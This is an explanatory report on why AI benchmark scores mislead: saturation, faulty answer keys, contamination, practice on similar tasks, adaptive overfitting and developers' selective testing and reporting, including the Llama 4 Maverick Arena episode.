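Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated, at 54.5% of those more than five years old compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This difference was not statistically significant, although age was among the most consistent predictors in a regression that included the benchmarks' other properties. The study compares benchmarks of different ages at one moment and doesn't follow any of them over time, so it doesn't show how long a typical benchmark takes to saturate. Its clearest evidence about speed may be the 42.9% figure, because those benchmarks were saturated within two years of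 release.

Test size was the other consistent predictor of saturation, and larger tests were less saturated. This is partly because of the formula for the saturation index, which gives the larger of two benchmarks a lower value even if their top scores are identical. It still makes sense to use larger tests, because they can detect smaller differences between models.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for design choices that might keep a benchmark useful for longer. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, and they conclude that secrecy alone is not a long-term defence. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. The study therefore gives little reason to stop keeping questions secret.

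The result on answer format is more convincing. The researchers compared 28 benchmarks that have closed answers, such as multiple choice, with 31 where models write their own answers. The two groups were similar in age and did not differ meaningfully in saturation.

Benchmarks written by experts seemed less likely to stop distinguishing between models than crowdsourced ones, even at similar ages. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may still explain part of the difference. Experts may also write harder questions. If so, anyone could get the same benefit by making a test harder, at least until models improve enough to answer it.

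### Two tests that were meant to stay hard

Humanity's Last Exam was created because models were saturating older tests so quickly. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI. The organisers rejected proposed questions that leading models could already answer, so the low initial scores were partly due to the design.

In early 2025 the best model scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be the last academic exam of its kind (Phan et al.). By August 2026 Artificial Analysis had measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5, a difference well within what chance could produce. In November 2026, 22 months after the 8% result, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic let the model use tools, so the rise from 55.5% partly reflects a change in test setup.

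Models progressed even faster on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Models can run Python code while they work, and they submit a short program that returns the answer. At the benchmark's launch in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI then commissioned 50 harder, research-level problems, known as Tier 4, and completed the set on 30 June 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

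In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98% on a corrected version of Tier 4. With about 40 problems in the set, that means the model missed only one. On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI now considered Tier 4 saturated. The set had lasted just over 14 months. (OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models' scores need more scrutiny than those of other developers.)

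### Wrong answers in the answer key

No model could have been expected to score 98% on the original Tier 4, because too many of the questions or official answers were faulty. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in the whole benchmark. People then checked the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version of 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected 12 and removed seven. If all 19 of those errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a solver who got every problem right would have scored 62%.

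Errors like these create a false ceiling. Suppose the answer key is wrong on a share *e* of the items, and a model gets a share *q* of the items right. If its right answers are spread evenly and it never happens to match a wrong key, its score is

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,q$$

If the answer key to a 300-item test is wrong for 30% of the items, two models that actually answer 95% and 90% correctly will score 66.5% and 63%. Both will appear to have a lot left to learn, even though the better one has almost mastered the material. The errors also make the models harder to tell apart, because they shrink the gap between them from 2.3 ordinary standard errors to 0.9. On a leaderboard this would look like stagnation, and researchers might look for weaknesses in the models instead of errors in the answer key.

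Faulty software tests can have the same effect by rejecting working code, as happened on SWE-bench Verified.

Choosing questions that models fail tends to raise the share with wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the question will appear to have failed, and the question will stay in the test. For example, if experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and current models can solve 80% of the sound ones, screening removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190. It keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so their share rises from 5% to about 21%. Carefully checking the questions that remain can reduce these errors.

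Checking a benchmark's questions is hard when few people can solve them. In the first months of Humanity's Last Exam, its makers removed errors that the public had reported and questions that a web search could easily answer. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, says some of the removed questions were replaced from a reserve pool. The two organisations later released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its index, and in October 2026 it measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves room for better models to score higher.

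The smaller size makes scores less precise. At a score of 68%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 questions and about 0.9 with 2,500. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile, because adding questions reduces random error but doesn't fix a wrong answer key.

Corrections also make progress harder to track. A newer model can score higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath than an older model did on the original partly because the grader now accepts right answers it used to reject. To measure how much the models improved, evaluators have to run both on the same version.

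### Has the model mastered the task?

If a saturated benchmark covers a skill well and its answer key is correct, scores near 100% mean that models have that skill. Scores can also converge because the benchmark has too few items or its scoring is too coarse to show the differences that remain.

Changing how a benchmark is scored can help to tell models apart. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. On single attempts, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%, which would normally count as saturation. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across a family, the same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, widening the spread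 from two points to about twelve.

Much of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will succeed on all of four independent attempts only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also selected prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so their results don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. But the experiment shows that models with nearly equal scores can differ in reliability, which matters to anyone who wants to use one without checking its work. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which suggests a specific weakness that the overall score of 96% to 98% didn't reveal.

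The evidence for mastery is stronger on FrontierMath's Tier 4. The problems come from many branches of mathematics, experts had corrected the answers, and the model that scored 98% had already helped to solve open problems that were not on any test. The model had mastered research-level problems with a definite answer that a program can check. Such problems are a large part of mathematics, but they do not include choosing which questions to study.

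Epoch AI's next test, described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, contains 68 significant problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, and the proof-checking language Lean verifies the result. The test has no answer key that could contain errors, although someone could still translate a problem into Lean incorrectly. Once someone publishes a proof, later models may learn it in training, so solving that problem again would show little. Ordinary benchmarks share this limitation to a lesser degree.

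### Why a saturated test can't show that a model is safe

Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model fails to write simple software exploits, even with good tools and several attempts, it probably can't carry out an attack that requires harder ones.

A score near the maximum sets only a lower limit on a model's ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Two models with that score could still differ greatly in the attacks they can carry out. A full score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since the benchmark may leave out much of what a real attack requires, but the developer can no longer use the benchmark to rule that danger out.

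Anthropic faced this problem in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The company's safety policy called for stronger protections if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Earlier models had failed tests meant to detect this ability, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of them. Anthropic instead relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who judged that the model could not do the job. Their opinion is relevant evidence because they knew both the model and the work. But outsiders cannot repeat the assessment, and the researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

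A false ceiling creates the opposite risk. If a regulator treats 80% on a test of dangerous knowledge as a warning sign, and a quarter of the official answers are wrong, a model that knew everything on the test would score about 75% and never trigger the warning. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation on a flawed benchmark the worst case for governance, because it makes people wrongly confident that they have settled a question about a model's abilities. They add that regulators who write a fixed list of benchmarks into their rules may not be able to update it as fast as the benchmarks go out of date.

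Harder tests would restore the upper limit for a while, but they are becoming expensive. If a test had 50 tasks that each took a specialist 32 hours, having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours, before any model was tested. Trials that compare what people can do with and without an AI system measure the danger more directly, but they can take months, and the developer may release a more capable model in that time.

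## How much of a score comes from having seen or practised the questions?

A language model may score well on a benchmark because it knows the subject, but three other things can also raise its score. *Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies of them, in the model's training data. *Training on the test task* means training on material that resembles a benchmark without containing its items, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions. *Adaptive overfitting* occurs when researchers spend years keeping whichever designs score best on one test set and end up with designs that suit those particular items. It can happen even if no model trains on anything like the test. The three affect model rankings differently, and a check for one can miss the others.

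### Questions in the training data

Language models train on vast amounts of text from the web, where most public benchmarks can also be found. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the items and can solve a share *q* of the rest. Its score is

$$\text{score} = m + (1-m)\,q$$

A model that can solve 60% of the items and has memorised a fifth of them will score 68%. It will rank above a model that can solve 65% and has memorised none, so contamination can put models in the wrong order as well as inflate their scores. The inflation is *m*(1 − *q*), where *m* is the share of items memorised and *q* is the share the model can solve without memorisation, so it shrinks as models improve. A model that can solve 95% of the items gains only one percentage point from memorising a fifth.

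Developers look for contamination by searching their training data for benchmark text. The simplest search looks for long runs of identical words. It can miss paraphrased items and new datasets derived from a benchmark, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 benchmark items to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similarities in meaning. This is far harder to do for all the web text in a model's training data, and only someone who has the data can do it.

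Outsiders can give a model the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, it has very probably seen the question, but a model that fails may still have learned the answer without being able to recite the question.

Another method compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Much lower scores on the newer questions suggest that the model had memorised answers to the older ones, as can happen with software fixes that have been public for years. But the newer questions may also be harder.

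### Newly written twins of a test

The most direct check is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, was an obvious candidate because the top models scored over 95% on it by mid-2024. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned people to write such a test, GSM1k. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed about as many steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, since models do worse with large numbers. This left 1,205 of the initial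 2,108 problems.

People could hardly tell problems in the new test, GSM1k, from those in GSM8K. When they had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. GSM1k was also no harder for people. In 15 minutes, 14 other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems.

The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models dropped little or not at all. Even the models that dropped most could do some mathematics. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

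Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone, and thought it more likely that the model could solve the problems whether or not it had seen them. The formula above also supports this explanation. A small drop on new problems shows that a model didn't need leaked answers, but it doesn't rule out a leak.

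The researchers also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, assuming that models assign higher probability to text they were trained on. The scores of models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop further, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose published training data contained a handful of GSM8K problems, assigned the text a very high probability, yet their scores barely dropped. Math-Shepherd, a model built on Mistral, had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues concluded that memorised questions were probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or kept the version of a model that did best on the benchmark.

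### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Later in 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple found an easier way to produce new problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new versions of the 100-question test. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions, often by more than a standard deviation. The drop from the original questions to the new versions was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

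Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also proposed a much broader one, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open-weight. Their statistical analysis accounted for how much of a problem's difficulty its 50 variants share. The drop was significant for only eight models, even before correcting for having run 20 tests. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although *GSM-Symbolic* had reported that the range did not increase significantly. When the researchers controlled for the larger numbers, the drop remained significant for four of the eight.

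Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompt to see why those eight models did worse. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself, so the drop probably came from calculation errors. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B did worse only when the example solutions had their original wording, and the only explanation the researchers could find was patterns learned in training.

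This reanalysis removes much of the support for a general claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance. The count of 21 models out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them answered the same 100 questions. If those were easier than the variants, every model's score would be pushed down on the variants.

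Neither study tested a model newer than 2024. *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) tested 34 models, many of them more recent, on 130 high-school competition problems and 520 rewordings. The rewordings changed the story and variable names but kept the numbers and answers. GPT-5's score went from 97.7% on the original problems to 96.9% on the rewordings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 96.1% to 96.3%. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, fell from 75.4% to 63.8%. Most drops were smaller, and many could be due to chance, because the standard error of a 75% score on 130 problems is almost 4 points.

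As in GSM1k, small models lose the most and the strongest lose almost nothing. Memorised answers can't account for much of what the best current models do in mathematics, because some have helped to solve open problems, which had no published solutions.

### Practice on similar questions

A new set of questions can expose memorised answers, but it can't show how much a model practised similar questions. A model trained on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K will do just as well on GSM1k, a newer set in the same style.

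*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why practice on similar problems matters for a test of reasoning. A model that has seen three problems of one kind may have to reason step by step to solve a fourth. After seeing 10,000, it may be able to solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern.

Some developers add question-and-answer material to their training data. Others try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate approach, in which researchers ranked web documents by similarity to benchmark examples, trained a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and used it to select training text.

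Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of such practice on comparisons between models. They tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had further training to follow instructions. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They then fitted this equation to the scores on each test:

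$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used to train it, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Scores begin to rise above chance when log *C* reaches $c_e$, and α is how fast they rise after that. *N* is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models over older ones with the same training computation. ε is random noise.

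The newer models outscored the older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then gave all the models the same practice and retested them. For MMLU, the practice was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

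Another experiment shows that memorised questions were probably not the cause. ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, have four possible answers per question. The usual format doesn't list these answers for the model, and the evaluator counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the answers as options A to D and asked for a letter. The questions were the same in both formats, so the lead came from skill at multiple choice rather than at science or common sense.

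Removing the list of answer options also nearly eliminated the newer models' lead on MMLU. Much of that lead therefore came from skill at the format rather than from greater knowledge, which is how people usually interpret a higher MMLU score. This fits the finding by Desai and colleagues that tests with the same answer format tend to give similar results.

Practice also changed the order of model families. Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. With equal practice, all three families performed about equally for the same amount of training computation. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured relative to computation, shrank to about a sixth. (The newer models still had a practical advantage, because many were smaller and so cheaper to run.)

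### Does equal practice reveal ability or create it?

One objection to this method is that training on 600,000 mathematics examples might teach a model mathematics, not just make it familiar with the test. Older and newer models could then score equally after practice even if the newer ones had been better at mathematics before.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a form of practice that teaches a model much less. The model first trains on a single problem with its official answer, which shows it what kind of response the test requires. It then attempts the benchmark's own questions many times without seeing the official answers, and training rewards it for giving its most frequent answer to each question. To check that the models were not just adapting to particular questions, the researchers let them practise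 on half of a test and scored them on the other half. The results for the two halves were almost the same.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. Those versions reportedly led the original by 27 points on average, but the lead nearly vanished once every model had practised. One official answer can't teach a model much mathematics, so the original model probably had most of the ability already. It might instead have memorised the benchmark, with practice helping it recall the answers, but the researchers saw a similar pattern in Llama models.

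Some improvements remained after practice. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, kept its lead. This makes it more likely that its extra training added real ability.

Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in the earlier method, which is that a comparison after equal practice can depend on which practice material is used. When they gave one model 1,000 practice examples, its accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of the examples.

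Whether to adjust for practice depends on what someone wants to know. Someone who will use a model as it comes should look at the unadjusted score on a task like their own, because a model that has practised that task really is better at it. The adjusted score matters more to a company that plans to train a model further on its own data. It also matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a new training method improves reasoning, a question on which the 27-point lead was very misleading.

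Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think a ban on training for benchmarks would be futile, because existing methods of detecting what a model has trained on succeed only partly. They compare it to banning altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

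### What happens when a whole field reuses one test set?

The usual formula for the standard error assumes that nobody used the test results to choose the model, but researchers try many designs and build on the ones that score well. Suppose they test 100 designs on the same 500 items, and each has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error is 1.8 points, so if the errors are independent, the luckiest design will score about 84.5%. If everyone then copies that design, the field will appear to have gained about 4.5 points, although true accuracy is still 80%. A search for contamination would find nothing, because no test item has entered the training data.

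Adaptive overfitting could affect models' rankings as well as their scores. Researchers have had more opportunities to adapt later designs to the test, so those designs might rank above older ones without being better.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this in computer vision. By then, researchers had been competing for about ten years on the same ImageNet photographs and on the smaller images of another test, CIFAR-10. Recht's team built a new test set for each, taking images from the same sources as the originals and giving the labellers the same instructions.

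Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed, however, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A-large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
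| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

To find out why scores fell, Recht and colleagues divided the change into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error rates on the original and new test sets. Let $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ be the error rates it would have on an unlimited supply of images from the original and new selection processes. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

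The first part is adaptive overfitting, the second is any difference between the two selection processes, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one point in either direction, far too little to explain the drop.

Comparing many models can help distinguish adaptive overfitting from a difference in the images, which one model's scores cannot do. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the original photographs, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new test, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point lead on the old test became a lead of about 11 points on the new one.

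Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, they reproduced the original scores almost exactly. This is good evidence that a decade of competition produced real improvements in image recognition. It also means small decisions about which images to include can change accuracy by more than ten points.

### Hardt's case for rankings

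Moritz Hardt uses results like these to explain how benchmarks helped the field progress despite their faults. His argument appears in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that introduces his book on the subject. He accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and misrepresent what models can do. Statisticians recommended keeping test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use.

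His explanation is that a benchmark's scores are unreliable but its rankings often stay the same on other data. A harder set of images lowers every model's score, but the better model usually stays ahead. Researchers improving a design mostly need to know which of two versions is better, and they can learn that from a ranking even if both scores are wrong.

Hardt's best evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible in everything except size. When researchers trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. If benchmarking had led the field to fit its designs to one set of photographs, the order should have changed.

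Benchmarks may not deserve all the credit for the progress of the 2010s, since there is no way to test what would have happened without them. Larger datasets and faster computers also helped. But the replications show that competition on ImageNet steered researchers towards better designs, which is the most important part of Hardt's case.

### What stable rankings leave open

The evidence from ImageNet doesn't show that rankings of language models are equally reliable. In both the rebuilt ImageNet and the ImageNot experiments, researchers compared models that had mostly trained on the same images. Language models train on different and often secret data, so a worse model can rank higher because it practised more. Giving all the models equal practice makes the comparison more like the ImageNet ones. When Wang and Heckel ranked models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, the two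 rankings disagreed considerably at first and became much more similar once all the models had practised.

Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt compares to designing a fair voting system. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and a leaderboard sorts models by average rank. A comes first, with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two models that do worse than both on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2, so B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way. He writes that no method of combining rankings is perfect, and that a more varied set of tasks necessarily makes the combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes. He is more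 hopeful about benchmarks as a whole. According to Quanta Magazine, he considers them fundamentally broken but "not unfixable".

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show that a test measures what its name suggests. Raji and colleagues objected that people treated ImageNet as a test of general visual understanding. Repeating ImageNet with new photographs can't answer that objection, because the repeat uses the same kind of labels. ImageNot answers it only in part, because it also tests sorting images into categories.

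A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough to use. PNASNet-large was at or near the top on both sets of ImageNet photographs, but it mislabelled 17% of one set and 28% of the other. Someone who wants to rely on its labels needs to know how often it will mislabel their own photographs.

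## How do developers' choices about testing and reporting raise scores?

A single developer can pick the luckiest of many designs, as a whole research field can, by testing several versions of a model in the weeks before a launch and publishing the best result.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the highest score. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the published score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 points, too high. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of versions and shows how often the usual 95% confidence interval around the published score would contain the true score.

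| Versions tested | Average overstatement | Interval contains the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 2 | 6 points | 95% |
| 10 | 15 points | 78% |
| 27 | 20 points | 50% |
| 50 | 22 points | 28% |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions but in proportion to the error, so a test with four times as many items halves both.

In practice the versions differ, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is real. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten versions will score about 22 points above the average. About half of that lead is real, and the other half would disappear in a new test.

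The same thing happens across a leaderboard even if every developer submits only one model, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) call this the leaderboard winner's curse and find it large enough to make the apparent winner statistically fragile.

### Setups, attempts and chosen benchmarks

A developer can also keep one model and try many prompts, tools and settings. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect on 11 open-weight models, using automated searches for the best setup. The winning setup's score on the data used to choose it consistently overstated how well the tuned model would do on new data. Tuning can also produce real gains, but they may apply only to that setup. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher in a setup adapted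 for OpenAI's models than in the standard one.

More computation per question raises scores too. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, and its attempts are independent. If it answers each question five times and submits the majority answer, its score rises to 68%. With 25 attempts it rises to 85%, at 25 times the cost. Voting lowers the score on questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Users get the benefit of 25 attempts only if they pay for them. Reporting the best of several attempts is more misleading when the grader picks it, as in Codex's pass@100 results.

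Finally, developers choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance, so each developer can publish an accurate table in which its own model always wins. Real differences between the models give developers even more to choose from.

### How votes become ratings

The best-documented dispute over such choices concerns Chatbot Arena, a public voting site later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors have submitted more than 10 million comparisons, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026).

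A simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. It gives each AI model *i* a positive strength $\pi_i$, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The published rating, *R*, is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. The site chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of decisive votes, and a lead of 15 points to winning 52%. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A should win 76% of decisive votes against C, even if the two have never been compared directly.

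That inference requires a chain of comparisons linking the models and a similar mix of prompts throughout. The ratings also contain random error from the votes. Against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are precisely known, the standard error is roughly 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. An error of 10 points, as in the first example, is therefore realistic for a new model.

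### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Willison reported the second place in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction noting that Meta's announcement had credited the rating to "an experimental chat version", a different model from the one it had released.

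Arena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

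heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Voters may have preferred the experimental version's answers, but its rating was not a reliable measure of the model readers could use.

### Private testing

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site in the month before Llama 4 came out. They analysed data on about two million votes and 243 models, and sampled the site's anonymous models between January and March 2025. They also found ten private versions from Google over that whole period. Developers could withdraw these versions without publishing their scores. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which develops models that compete on the site.

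The most disputed question is how much private testing raises a rating. The paper gives inconsistent estimates, about 100 points from ten versions in a summary but about 50 points from 20 versions in the detailed account of its simulation. Arena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the original simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model and that its result depended entirely on the assumed variation between versions. In its own simulation, based on real votes, Arena found that luck added about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The rough formula above gives about 14, so Arena's figure is plausible.

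Choosing the best of 20 versions would raise a score by 50 points only if the versions' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than voting error alone would cause. Most of that gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the versions. Arena considers this part of the gain legitimate because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is a fair answer if the version Arena's voters like best is also the best for other people, but the Llama 4 case gives reason to doubt that it is.

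Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, and a 17-point difference could easily arise by chance. But four other models ranked between the two entries, so a developer who published only the higher rating would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That difference is more than twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

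Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its published policy had covered pre-release testing since March 2024, that any developer could request such testing, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. That suggests the old policy had not made this clear, which could explain why Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

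### Who gets the voters' questions?

Developers who run their models on their own servers can see every prompt that visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena objected to an early figure of 8.8% for open models because it left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and gave the correct share as 40.9%. The two sides' figures are close when they cover the same categories, since the paper's shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

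Those prompts are useful because visitors repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts in the paper's December 2024 sample appeared again word for word in January. To see what a developer might gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material but different shares of Arena data. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

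| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a model instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that a rating on the site would rise as much. Arena is right about the size of the effect, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on visitors' prompts can improve answers to similar prompts without making a model more knowledgeable.

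The paper also complained that Arena had stopped showing 205 models, although it had officially listed only 47. Prompts change over time, and a retired model keeps a rating based on the old ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one while the mix of prompts shifted changed the order of the other three.

### Which criticisms survive?

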